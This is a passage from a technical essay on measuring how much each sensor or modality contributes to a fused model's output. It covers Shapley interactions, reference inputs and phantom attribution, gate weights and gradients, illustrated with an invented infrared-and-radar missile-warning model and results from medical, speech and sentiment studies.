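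Several papers from late 2026 nevertheless use a rise in InterSHAP as evidence that a training method taught a model to combine its inputs better:

- *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an increase from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on UR-FUNNY, a humor-detection dataset, and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on MIMIC, a set of hospital records.
- *InfMasking* (2026) reports increases from 0.25 to 8.91 percent and from 3.81 to 6.73 percent on two datasets of memes, and describes the levels as modest.

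These increases could reflect more synergy or more redundancy, since either would raise the score. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs InterSHAP with "conditional recovery", the fused model's accuracy on cases that the single-modality predictors get wrong. High conditional recovery is hard to explain by redundancy.

With three or more inputs, the choice of interaction formula also matters. InterSHAP uses the older *Shapley interaction index*, whose terms need not add up to the total change in output, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a majority rule. Suppose a warning model took inputs from one infrared satellite and two radar sites, and reported an attack whenever any two of them detected a missile. Shapley–Taylor gives each input 0 by itself and each pair 1/3, which matches the rule. The older index gives every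 pair 0, because a pair's effect is +1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present, and these cancel. InterSHAP would therefore put interactions at 0 percent, even though no input can trigger an alert alone.

### Whole sensors or small pieces

MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) treats each word fragment (token) of a text and each patch of an image as a separate player. It calculates a Shapley value for each piece, takes the absolute values, adds them up within each modality and converts the two sums into shares. Parcalabescu and Frank used it to compare models that process images and text, and found that some relied more on the image, some relied more on the text, and CLIP relied about equally on both.

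They score the model's output rather than its accuracy because accuracy can hide an input's influence, which is also a problem in warning. If a model gives one wrong answer with the image and a different wrong answer without it, its accuracy is zero both times, so the image seems not to matter even if it caused the mistake. A score based on output also needs no true answer, so an analyst could calculate it during an alert. The SHAPE scores of Hu and colleagues also treat whole modalities as players, but they can't be used during an alert because they measure accuracy over a dataset. When both modalities are absent, SHAPE uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. On real warning records that guess is always right, so the credits could add up to at most zero.

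Using pieces of a sensor's data as players, instead of whole sensors, creates two problems. The first is that a sensor's share can depend on its number of pieces. Suppose an alert requires one piece of infrared data and three pieces of radar data, and losing any of the four cancels it. Each piece gets 1/4, so radar's share is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent when the players are whole sensors. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this effect by cutting the image into more patches when the text is longer, so that the two sequences have similar lengths. Radar tracks and infrared images have no natural common unit, and any choice of pieces would partly determine the shares.

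The other problem is that MM-SHAP drops the sign of each piece's contribution before adding them up. If one part of the radar data adds 3 to the log-odds of attack and another part subtracts 3, radar has no net effect, but MM-SHAP still counts 6 for radar. If infrared contributed a single piece worth +6, the shares would be 50/50, although all of the net increase in the log-odds came from infrared. Parcalabescu and Frank drop the signs deliberately, because they want to know whether a piece affects the output in either direction. That is a reasonable aim for studying a model, but a crew needs to know the direction.

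*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) again treats patches and tokens as the players, but it calculates the interaction between every patch and every token and keeps the sign of each interaction. The score is the model's raw output for an answer or, in image search, the similarity between image and text. The *synergy ratio* is the positive interactions as a fraction of the total strength of all interactions.

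Even with signs, the ratio does not separate good answers from bad ones. Asked "Are both dogs white?" about a picture of a white dog and a brown one, a model correctly answered no with a synergy ratio of about 41 percent. In another case, with a ratio of 62 percent, the model gave the wrong color for a bottle top because the question interacted strongly with colorful objects elsewhere in the picture. Wang and Wang interpret a negative interaction as "conflict or redundancy", but these are nearly opposite situations for a warning crew. Redundant sensors both point to the same missile, while conflicting ones might show a plume in one place and a track in another.

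Whole-sensor terms can usually distinguish these. If each sensor alone gives an attack probability of 95 percent but the two together give 30 percent, the interaction is about −1.6. Redundancy alone could not make it that low, and there is no alert to confirm.

Analyzing whole sensors also takes much less computation. Two sensors need four runs of the model, and the result is exact for the chosen reference input. Each added piece doubles the number of combinations, so MM-SHAP and MultiSHAP can test only a sample of them. With 128 samples, MultiSHAP took 70 seconds per case on a laptop. Military hardware would be faster, but four runs would fit much more easily into an alert, when time is short.

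### Additive on one scale and not on another

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test whether interactions affect a model's answers at all. Their method, EMAP, replaces the model's outputs with the closest approximation that adds one score for the text to one score for the image. It runs the model on every pairing of texts and images in a test set, including mismatched ones. The new output for a case is its text's average output over all the images, plus its image's average output over all the texts, minus the overall average. If accuracy falls, the model was using interactions to get answers right.

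On two question-answering datasets designed to require both inputs, replacing the model with its additive version cut accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent. On seven tasks that used social media posts and were not designed this way, only one model got noticeably worse, by 2.4 points. On the other six, the best model and its additive version chose the same answer in more than 95 percent of cases on average, about as often as two training runs of the same model agree. Some of these models had beaten simple additive ones, which many researchers would have taken as proof that they had learned interactions.

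The result that Hessel and Lee derive for simple logical rules matters more for dual phenomenology. Two yes/no inputs allow 16 rules, and an additive score can reproduce all of them except "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither". It can therefore reproduce "both required" and "either sufficient". If a model adds one point for each sensor that detects a missile, a threshold of 1.5 points requires both sensors and a threshold of 0.5 requires only one.

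Both rules would therefore pass as additive under EMAP. Across all four combinations of inputs, it changes the both-required outputs from 0, 0, 0 and 1 to −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and the either-sufficient outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 1 to 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25. With a cutoff of 0.5, every decision stays the same. Finding that interactions make no difference to accuracy therefore doesn't answer the crew's question.

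It also shows that an interaction belongs to a scale as much as to a model. The sensor points add up exactly, but the yes/no decisions calculated from them have interactions of +1 or −1. The invented warning model from the first section, with its starting log-odds of −6, behaves in the same way:

| Infrared and radar terms | Radar's Shapley share, log-odds | Interaction, log-odds | Radar's Shapley share, probability | Interaction, probability |
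|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 and +9 | 50% | 0 | 50% | −0.90 |
| +4.5 and +4.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | +0.59 |
| +9 and +1 | 10% | 0 | 2% | +0.03 |

On the log-odds scale the interaction is always zero, because the model adds the evidence from the two sensors. It therefore cannot distinguish an alert that each sensor supports on its own (+9 and +9) from one that neither does (+4.5 and +4.5). The interaction on the probability scale can help distinguish them. With a 90 percent threshold, *I* and *R* must each be at least 0.9 for both sensors to support the alert on their own, and *B* cannot exceed 1, so the interaction is at most −0.8 + *N*. If an alert's interaction is at or below that limit, each sensor alone must give a probability of at least 70 percent. However, an analyst who has *I* and *R* can more simply compare each with the threshold.

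The radar share also depends on the scale, so an attribution share means almost nothing unless its scale is stated. In the bottom row, the radar share for the same alert and model is 10 percent in log-odds and 2 percent in probability.

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) faced this choice in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, a study of models that predict brain cancer survival from microscope images of tumors and measurements of gene activity (RNA). The models output a *log-risk*, whose exponential multiplies a patient's baseline risk. Swift and colleagues scored the log-risk rather than its exponential, because the exponential turns sums into products and would create interactions that the models had not learned.

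The effect is large. Suppose that images alone give a log-risk of 0.4, RNA alone gives 0.6, both give 1.0 and neither gives 0, so the interaction is zero. Converted to relative risks, these outputs are about 1.49, 1.82, 2.72 and 1. The interaction is then about 0.4, and InterSHAP would attribute nearly a quarter of the model's behavior to the interaction.

Swift and colleagues found that fusion was nearly additive on the log-risk scale in four model designs, using data from 575 patients. Images got 37 to 44 percent of the credit, RNA 52 to 60 percent and interactions 3 to 5 percent. Even the design that multiplied the inputs together had an interaction share of only 3.7 percent. The three more elaborate designs ranked pairs of patients correctly about 81 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the simplest, but their interaction shares were no larger. Swift and colleagues conclude that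 the gains came from adding up complementary evidence, but acknowledge that training the image and RNA components separately before fusion might have produced the additive pattern.

The interaction shares may be too low. The printed formulas include half of the interaction term in each of the credits for images and RNA, then count half of it again as interaction. InterSHAP's original definition counts the whole term as interaction and none of it in the credits. If the software follows the printed formulas, the original definition would give interaction shares of roughly 6 to 10 percent, and fusion would still be mostly additive.

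A logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee that result. Hasić and colleagues scored log-odds when they tested a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph and a description. Interactions made up 28 to 38 percent of the total, depending on the length of the description. Developers of a fused warning model would have to measure whether it combines radar and infrared evidence additively.

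### Speech recognition in rising noise

A useful radar share should fall when jamming or clutter degrades the radar data. Speech recognition offers a close parallel, because some models combine a voice recording with video of the speaker's lips, and researchers can control how much noise they add to the recording. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) added noise to the recordings for six such models. Following MM-SHAP, it treated small pieces of audio and video as players and ignored the signs of their Shapley values. It used the log-probability of each piece of text the model produced as the score.

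In clean speech, audio got 63 to 73 percent of the credit in most of the models. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, audio's share was 39 to 46 percent. Most of the decline came once the noise was louder than the speech. On a set of BBC recordings, audio's share in a model called Llama-AVSR fell from 65.4 percent in clean speech to 62.2 percent when noise and speech were equally loud, and to 46.0 percent at −10 decibels.

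The shares moved in the right direction, but not in every model. Auto-AVSR stayed near 57 percent audio at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to its fusion step, which applies the same learned weights regardless of input quality. Another model, Whisper-Flamingo, gave audio 40 percent at −10 decibels on recordings of TED talks and 88.3 percent on the BBC recordings. They suggest this is probably because its video component had been tuned on the TED talks and worked poorly on the BBC material. So audio's share depended at least as much on the condition of the video input as on the noise in the audio.

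Any share has the weakness that it can change when the input's own evidence does not. If radar adds 3 to the log-odds and infrared adds 9, radar's share is 25 percent. If cloud then cuts the infrared term to 3 while radar still adds 3, radar's share doubles to 50 percent.

Cappellazzo and colleagues regard the 39 to 46 percent at −10 decibels as a persistent bias toward audio. Their ablation results suggest that part of this apparent bias may come from the method. In clean speech, removing the video hardly changed any model's error rate, and Auto-AVSR failed almost completely on video alone. With accuracy as the score, the whole-sensor formula would give video close to zero credit in Auto-AVSR, but its actual share was about 43 percent. A share above zero is plausible, because log-probability is a more sensitive score than accuracy and video may help when only some of the audio is missing.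 But dropping the signs also means that small contributions in opposite directions add to the credit instead of canceling, and a noisy or unhelpful input could produce many of them.

The shares were also unrelated to whether the transcription was right. At −10 decibels, audio's share in the Omni-AVSR model was 45 to 46 percent for both accurate and inaccurate transcriptions, and Whisper-Flamingo showed no consistent trend either.

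## What stands in for the missing sensor

The methods so far compare a model's output on real data with its output when one or both sensors are missing. But a fused model cannot run without input for both sensors, so the analyst has to replace the missing data with a reference input. Only run *B* uses real data from both sensors. The other three runs depend on the reference input, and so does every drop, Shapley value and interaction term that the analyst calculates from them.

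Changing the reference can greatly change an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. If the reference sets both inputs to 0, each gets half the credit. If it sets the first to 1 and the second to 0, the second gets all the credit, because an input that equals its reference always gets zero. In a warning model that requires both sensors, a reference in which neither detects anything would split the credit 50/50, while one in which the satellites already show a plume would give radar 100 percent. Both results are correct, since each compares the same alert with a different reference.

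### Three meanings of "no radar"

A warning system can lack a radar detection for three reasons. The radar may be down or may not cover the area. It may be working while the missile is still too low for it to detect, as in the first minutes after an ICBM launch. Or it may have searched the part of the sky where the missile should be and detected nothing, which is the only one of the three that is evidence against an attack.

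Tracking theory can quantify that evidence. *The Role of Bounded Fields-of-View and Negative Information in Finite Set Statistics* (LeGrand and Ferrari, 2020) applies Bayes' rule to a sensor that reports no detection. The rule multiplies the probability weight of each possible position inside the sensor's field of view by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the sensor would detect an object there. Positions outside the field of view keep their weight because the sensor did not search them.

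For a warning model, the radar term for "no detection" is ln[(1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)], where *f* is the chance of a false track. *Fusion of labeled RFS densities with minimum information loss* (2019), a study of sensor networks, simulated detection probabilities of 0.98 and 0.7 inside each sensor's field of view and 0 outside it. These values show how large the effect can be, although they are not figures for missile-warning radars. The table applies these probabilities to the invented model, with starting log-odds of −6, an infrared term of +9 and a false track once in 8,000 cases.

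| Why there is no radar detection | Radar term | Fused score | Above the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar down, or area not covered | 0 | 3.0 (95%) | yes |
| Missile not yet in view | 0 | 3.0 (95%) | yes |
| Radar that detects 70% of missiles found nothing | −1.2 | 1.8 (86%) | no |
| Radar that detects 98% of missiles found nothing | −3.9 | −0.9 (29%) | no |

The first two rows have the same score, but a missile that is not yet in view soon will be, and the radar will then detect it or not. If there is only an even chance that the missile has come into view, the lack of a detection by the better radar counts for −0.7 instead of −3.9, and the alert still stands, barely, at 91 percent. STRATCOM's coverage ratings are too coarse to show which case applies, because they describe a whole threat area rather than one predicted track at one moment.

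A single blank input does not distinguish between these situations. If the model treats a blank as an outage, it will output 95 percent even when a good radar has searched the right place and found nothing. If it treats a blank as an empty scan, it will output 29 percent in the minutes before any radar could have detected the missile, and it may suppress a real warning.

An outage can also shift the assessment. If developers included strikes on radar sites in their simulated attacks, a model could learn to treat the sudden loss of a radar as evidence of an attack.

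### A plume paired with a quiet day

Suppose that in training every simulated launch produced a clear radar track once the missile came into view, and every quiet day produced an empty scan. To remove radar from an alert issued ten minutes after a launch, an analyst keeps the infrared record of the plume and substitutes a radar scan from a quiet day. Each input is realistic, but the model never received such a pair in training, so training did not determine what it should output. The score might be 3 percent or 97 percent, depending on how the network extrapolates. An analyst who saw 3 percent would probably conclude that the alert had depended on radar.

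Researchers call such inputs *off-distribution*, and the errors they cause can systematically favor one answer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a model that correctly found a tumor in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture, the model's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They call this systematic error *missingness bias* and measure it by comparing how often a model gives each answer on complete and on blanked inputs. If a warning model tended to answer "no attack" whenever its radar input was blank, radar would look essential to every alert. If it tended to answer "attack" instead, radar would look redundant.

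Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a small linear correction to its output scores. They train the correction so that the corrected answer on a blanked input matches the model's answer on the complete input. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and was often competitive with methods that need much more computation, such as retraining.

A correction trained to keep the answer the same when inputs are blanked would be a poor choice for testing whether radar confirmed an alert. Expecting the same answer is reasonable when the blanked inputs are random patches of a brain scan, but the crew wants to know whether the answer changes without radar. If trained on radar-blanked alerts, the correction would push the infrared-only output back toward "attack" and hide some of the model's real dependence on radar.

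### Six possible reference inputs

The next table covers one alert, with infrared and radar terms of +9 each and a fused score of 12. Only the replacement for the radar data varies. The radar is the one that detects 98 percent of missiles in view.

| Reference input for radar | Question it answers | Drop from removing radar (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | What would the output be if every radar value were zero? | depends on the encoding |
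| Training average | What did this track add to an average radar picture? | depends on the network |
| Data from other cases, all quiet | What did it add to an unrelated radar scan? | 12.9 |
| Data from other cases, half of them attacks | The same, with a different mix of scans | 6.5 |
| Data drawn to match the infrared | What did radar add to what infrared already implied? | 0.9 |
| Learned "absent" marker | What would the model report with no radar data? | 9.0, if well trained |
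| Generated counterfactual | What separates this alert from a similar event that the model would not report? | depends on the search |

The attribution for the same track in the same alert ranges from 0.9 to 12.9, depending on what stands in for the missing sensor. The choice also affects separate support: infrared alone gives 95 percent and crosses the threshold when a well-trained absent marker replaces the radar input, but gives 29 percent and falls short when a quiet scan replaces it.

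**Zeros** are the easiest choice, but their meaning depends on how developers encoded the data. Many models receive standardized inputs, with the training average subtracted, so a zero is an average reading. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, point out that filling a gap with zeros then makes an absent face look like an average one. In raw data, zero may be physically impossible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a method for models of physical systems, recommends using the average for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density. An all-zero radar scan would also be unrealistic, because a real receiver always picks up some noise.

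**The training average** consists of plausible individual values, but the whole picture may not be plausible. The average of many radar scans with tracks in different places is a faint smear that no radar would produce. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change an attribution. But when *OperatorSHAP* compared zeros with averages on two physics problems, the attributions were about equally faithful.

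The best reference for one modality may also be wrong for another. *DocXEval* (2026) tested combinations of references on a model that uses a document's text, appearance and word positions. The model was least sensitive to an average image, a zero vector for position and a mask marker for text. Choosing the references with the least effect reduces the off-distribution problem, but it favors references that make a modality look unimportant. A reference could have little effect because it is realistic or because the model ignores that input.

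**Data from other cases** are real scans, and averaging over many of them avoids relying on one arbitrary scan. The result depends on which cases the analyst draws from. Real archives contain no attacks, so every draw is a quiet scan, and the comparison is with a radar that searched and found nothing. If simulated attacks are added to make up half the draws, radar's drop falls from 12.9 to 6.5. With either set of draws, many scans will not fit the infrared record, as with the plume and the quiet day.

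**Data drawn to match the remaining sensor** avoid most of these mismatches. Given the infrared data in this alert, the radar would show a track about 93 percent of the time. The model's average output over such draws would be about 0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × 29 = 95 percent, which is the probability of attack given the infrared data alone. By the law of total probability, the average always equals this probability if the model's probabilities are correct and the draws occur with the right frequencies. Matched data are therefore, in principle, the best reference for testing whether the infrared data alone could justify the alert.

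The result holds only for probabilities. Averaged in log-odds, the same draws give 11.1, so removing radar causes a drop of only 0.9, because most draws already contain a track. Radar then gets the least credit when it confirms what infrared predicted. Another difficulty is that the frequencies would have to come from simulated attacks. If the simulator supplied a track with every plume, infrared alone would seem to justify an assessment of nearly 100 percent. Sarpong and Commey note that matched and unmatched draws give the same values only when the inputs are independent, and a missile launch makes infrared and radar data depend on each other.

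**A learned absent marker** is a set of values that the model learns to associate with missing data when developers hide modalities during training. It is the best fit when a crew asks what the deployed system would have reported without radar. The answer is only as reliable as the training examples. If developers used one marker for every kind of absence, the model will have learned some average of the three meanings.

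**A generated counterfactual** is an edited version of the alert's own inputs. Hasić and colleagues use generative models to propose small edits to both inputs until the classifier changes its answer, and they keep edits that still work after the generator slightly reworks the image. They then restore the original inputs one at a time and record how the score changes. The method did well in controlled tests, but it can miss a sensor's contribution under dual phenomenology, where an alert requires both sensors. Editing either input cancels such an alert, so the search may change only the infrared data. Radar would then get zero credit because its original data and its reference are the same. The half-restored inputs may also be combinations that could not occur. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per case on one graphics processor, so it is better suited to auditing past alerts than to assessing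 a new one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each combination of modalities. An analyst who used this method would not need reference inputs, but as with any retraining, the results would no longer describe the deployed model alone.

*OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the reference with every attribution, as do Sarpong and Commey. This seems like a minimum requirement for missile warning, since a radar share of 40 percent could mean very different things depending on whether the reference is a quiet scan or a marker that the sensor is absent.

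### Credit for data that nobody collected

A sensor that supplied no data should get no credit for an alert, and any credit it does get is *phantom attribution*. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured it in models that predict whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months.

The study used 307 participants with complete data, 91 of whom developed dementia. Of the six modalities, Kamalov treated cognitive tests and demographics as always available and hid every possible combination of the other four (MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid measurements and genotype). This gave 15 patterns of missing data for each participant. The models made predictions under five strategies for handling missing data, and Kamalov calculated exact Shapley values, treating each modality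 as one player. The phantom share is the sum of the absolute Shapley values for the hidden modalities divided by the sum for all six.

Kamalov calculated the shares with two references, an input with every modality at its training average and a sample of real training participants. The table also shows how well each strategy ranked participants by risk (0.5 is chance).

| Strategy | What replaces a missing modality | Ranking score | Phantom share, average reference | Phantom share, sampled reference |
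|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | Training averages | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 20 sets of values predicted from the other modalities | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Missingness indicator | Training averages and a flag | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Placeholder | A learned vector | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Dropout | Nothing, as the model skips it | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

No strategy eliminated phantom attribution. The one zero in the table, for mean imputation with the average reference, is an artifact. The value that replaces a missing modality is identical to the reference, so the modality's credit must be zero whatever the model does. With the sampled reference, mean imputation has the second-highest phantom share. Kamalov therefore recommends the sampled reference as the default.

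With that reference, phantom attribution was 12 to 23 percent of the total, depending on the strategy. It rose steadily with the number of missing modalities, from 5 to 10 percent with one absent to 28 to 45 percent with all four absent. The missingness indicator had the lowest share, but with the sampled reference the difference between it and the placeholder and dropout strategies was within statistical noise. Kamalov had expected the placeholder and dropout strategies to give absent modalities little or no credit.

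Prediction quality did not reveal the problem. The ranking scores for the five strategies were within 0.016 of each other, and with complete data they were only slightly higher, at 0.907 to 0.916. The phantom credit also looked plausible. Amyloid PET got the largest share, and restoring a hidden PET scan changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26 to 43 percent of cases, more often than restoring any other modality. A doctor would therefore not be surprised to see PET ranked high, even for a patient who never had the scan. When Kamalov had language models write reports from these attributions, higher phantom shares made the models more likely to cite the missing tests as evidence.

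Kamalov offers two explanations. The model responds to imputed values, which are fabricated evidence, and a missing test can itself be informative because patients do not skip tests at random. The study cannot separate the two effects, but the second explanation fits the experiment poorly. Kamalov trained the models on participants with complete data and, for the placeholder and dropout strategies, hid modalities at random, so the models should have had no link between absence and outcome to learn.

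The sampled reference could give credit to a missing sensor even if the model handles missing data perfectly. In the invented warning model, suppose the radar link is down and the model correctly gives radar a term of 0. An analyst uses quiet scans from the archive as the reference, each worth −3.9. Radar's Shapley value is its own term minus the reference term, or 0 − (−3.9) = +3.9. If a quiet infrared reading is also worth −3.9, infrared gets 12.9 and the disconnected radar gets 23 percent of the credit. Because radar's value is positive, it would appear to a crew to support the attack assessment. The value correctly reflects that having no radar data is less reassuring than an empty scan, but it does not confirm an attack.

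### Marking data as missing

The simplest safeguard is to check the message log first and report no attribution for a sensor that sent nothing. This works when a sensor sends no data at all, but not when upstream software has filled the gap with estimates. The model then has to track which data are measured and which are estimated.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, built a model for diagnosing brain disorders that generates each missing modality from the patient's other data. The model then adds one learned vector to observed data and another to generated data. Observed modalities have a reliability of 1, and the model assigns generated ones a reliability between 0 and 1. It has several prediction branches, each of which uses a single modality, a pair or all of them. Reliability affects each branch's weight in the final probability, and the model divides each branch's contribution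 equally among the modalities that branch uses.

To test the marking, Wan and colleagues hid one modality at a time in patients with complete data. Every modality got less credit when it was generated than when it was observed. In a dataset of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, the credit for genetics fell from 27.5 to 16.8 percent. In a study of adolescents with attention deficit disorder, the credit for behavior and environment fell from 34.6 to 25.5 percent. These are improvements, but generated genetic data still got about three-fifths as much credit as real genetic data.

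It is also unclear how much of the fall came from the marks. When Wan and colleagues retrained the model without marks or reliability scores, they compared only the quality of its predictions. The retrained model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each diagnosis equal weight, was 0.6 and 0.8 points lower on the two datasets, less than the variation between training runs.

Generated data are especially unsuitable for dual phenomenology. If software generates a radar track from an infrared detection, the track contains no independent evidence of a missile, and crediting it counts the infrared data twice. *CERD* could not reduce that credit to zero. It also could not show that a sensor counted against the alert, because its contributions are never negative.

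Kong and colleagues take a different approach in a model that estimates how positive or negative a speaker's sentiment is from text, audio and video. The model uses a learned marker for gaps within a modality and a learned vector for an entirely absent modality, rather than trying to reconstruct the missing data. An absent modality has a weight of exactly zero in the core network's final sum. If all three are absent, the model gives a learned "no data" output, which Kong and colleagues trained by hiding all three modalities in about 1 percent of the altered training examples.

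This gives the *N* run a clear meaning, because it is the model's output when it has no data, instead of its response to an arbitrary blank. An absent modality also gets a Shapley value of zero, since adding it to any combination does not change the output. As with mean imputation, the zero follows from the choice of reference, but here the reference is the model's trained response to missing data. For missile warning, the learned output would need care, because if half the training examples were simulated attacks, the model could learn that no data means a 50 percent chance of attack, when the true starting probability is tiny.

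Kong and colleagues also found that data removed late in processing can leave traces. They usually hid words after a language model encoded the whole sentence, so the remaining words still carried some of the missing context. When they deleted the words before encoding, the model's F1 score fell from 0.639 to 0.607. Missile warning could have the same problem if satellite detections direct the radar's search. Blanking the fused model's infrared input would leave a radar track that might not exist without infrared, so the radar-only output would look more independent than it was.

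They acknowledge another flaw in their rule for identifying missing data. It treats any all-zero reading as missing, so the model can't distinguish real silence from a failed microphone. A radar's empty list of detections could be treated as missing in the same way, and the model would lose the only kind of radar silence that counts against an attack. To avoid this, developers would have to keep empty scans as data and give the model separate inputs for whether the radar was working, whether the predicted track was in view and how likely a detection was.

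## Attention weights, gradients and information measures

Ablation and Shapley values need reference inputs because they compare the real alert with runs in which a sensor is missing. Other methods avoid those runs by reading numbers that a fused model calculates while computing its score. These methods are fast and use only the alert's real data. But the model uses these numbers for other purposes, and they may be poor measures of how much a sensor changed the score.

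### Weights on a sensor's features

Many fused models turn each modality's data into a list of numbers, its *features*, and then use a *fusion gate* to set how heavily each list counts. *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026) describes a typical gate, in a model that rates buildings from tables, text and spatial data. A small network takes all three feature lists and gives each modality a number *s*. The softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1:

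weight of modality *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*)

The model multiplies each feature list by its weight and passes the results to later layers, which make the prediction. *Attention* produces weights in a similar way. The model in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026) combines the modalities with equal weights and calculates a "query" from the result. It then calculates a "key" for each modality, takes the dot product of each key with the query, and applies softmax to get the weights.

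Weights that add up to 100 percent look like attribution shares, and developers often present them that way. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports and averages its gate weights into one contribution figure per modality for each case. In *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026), a model classifies spoken remarks from their text, audio and video. For a warmly spoken "Happy Tuesday!", its gate put about 90 percent of the weight on audio, and the paper treats this as a sign that the gate had adapted to the more reliable modality.

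A weight is only one factor in a product, however. Its effect also depends on how much the features vary. Suppose a warning model calculates:

log-odds of attack = −6.9 + 0.9 × radar feature + 0.1 × infrared feature

The radar feature is 1.0 for an empty scan and 1.2 for a clear track. The infrared feature is 0 without a plume and 90 with one.

| Infrared | Radar | Log-odds | Probability of attack |
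|---|---|---|---|
| No plume | Empty scan | −6.00 | 0.2% |
| No plume | Clear track | −5.82 | 0.3% |
| Plume | Empty scan | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| Plume | Clear track | 3.18 | 96.0% |

Radar has 90 percent of the weight, but a clear radar track always raises the probability of an attack by less than one percentage point, while an infrared plume raises it by about 95 points. In log-odds, radar produces 2 percent of the total change. If the radar feature were stuck at 1.0, radar would produce none of the change, but its gate weight would still be 0.9.

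Parcalabescu and Frank point out that an input with a low attention weight can still have a large effect on the output, as a pinch of salt can change the taste of a whole dish. They add that attention weights are never negative, so the weights can't show whether an input counted for or against a result. When they changed one word of a caption so that it no longer matched the picture, an attention-based map of the CLIP model gave the wrong word about as much relevance as the right one. Radar data that counted against an attack could likewise get a high weight. Large models also have many layers of attention, with several sets of weights in each, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one figure per sensor.

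*BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) tested attention weights in a small model that combines heart, brain, activity and speech measurements from wearable devices. The weights stayed nearly equal. Their rank correlation with the effects of removing each type of measurement was between −0.32 and +0.32, where +1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Removal effects are an imperfect standard, since they can be zero for both sensors when either alone would justify the alert. But weights that hardly differ could not rank the sensors well by any standard. A variant with a separate quality gate did track how reliable each sensor was, with a correlation of 0.78. That would be useful to a crew, although a reliable radar can still have no influence on a particular alert.

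A model can be designed to give more weight to the input that influences its output less. Wei and colleagues studied a model that recognizes emotions from sound and video. With no noise in either input, a gate based on input quality weighted them equally, but removing the sound changed the output four times as much as removing the video. To compensate, they gave video 80 percent of the weight and sound 20 percent. Video's weight was high because the model relied on it too little, so reading the weights as contributions would lead to the wrong conclusion that video dominated. Wei and colleagues also found that a widely used weighting method still gave video considerable weight under extreme noise, so a high radar weight would not rule out jamming.

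Gates carry some information. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) tested a sentiment model with the video removed and found that the gates on video closed and those on audio opened, although the model had not been explicitly trained to do this. A similar test could show whether a warning model responds to a lost radar feed, but it would not measure what radar contributes when the feed is working.

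### Radar features that contain infrared data

The label "radar feature" is accurate only if nothing has mixed the two streams before the gate. Many models use *cross-attention*, which updates one modality's features with information from the other's. Suppose this step replaces the radar feature with a mix of 20 percent radar and 80 percent infrared, and leaves the infrared feature unchanged. A gate of 0.9 on "radar" and 0.1 on infrared puts a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on the original radar feature and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 on the infrared feature. If the radar link failed, the "radar" stream would still respond to a missile's plume because it contains infrared information.

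This arithmetic works only because the invented mixing step is a weighted sum. In a real network, later layers transform the mixture in ways that a single pair of percentages cannot describe.

*PQFA* (2026), which classifies paired images and text, applies its gate after cross-attention and calls the gate values "routing weights" between two mixed streams, not direct attributions to the raw text and image. The gate tended to favor the image-side stream, but the paper notes that removing the text could still hurt performance more than removing the image. *MoXGATE* (2025), which classifies gastrointestinal cancers from three kinds of molecular data, also applies "modality weights" after cross-attention and discusses them under the heading of modality importance. Those weights are learned constants that start at about a third each. They are the same for every patient, so they could not explain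 an individual result even if the streams were unmixed.

### Gradients in a confident alarm

A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly and everything else stays the same. *Gradient-times-input* multiplies each input value by its gradient, and an analyst can add up the products separately for radar and infrared. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each product is exactly what that input adds to the output compared with setting it to zero. For other models, each product is an estimate that assumes the gradient stays constant as the input goes to zero.

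That assumption fails badly when the output is saturated, or leveled off near its maximum. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent but only 0.0099 when *p* is 99 percent. The next table shows the method applied to the invented model from the first section, with each sensor's log-odds term treated as its input.

| Infrared and radar terms | Probability of attack | Slope | Infrared's attribution | Radar's attribution |
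|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4.5 and +4.5 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
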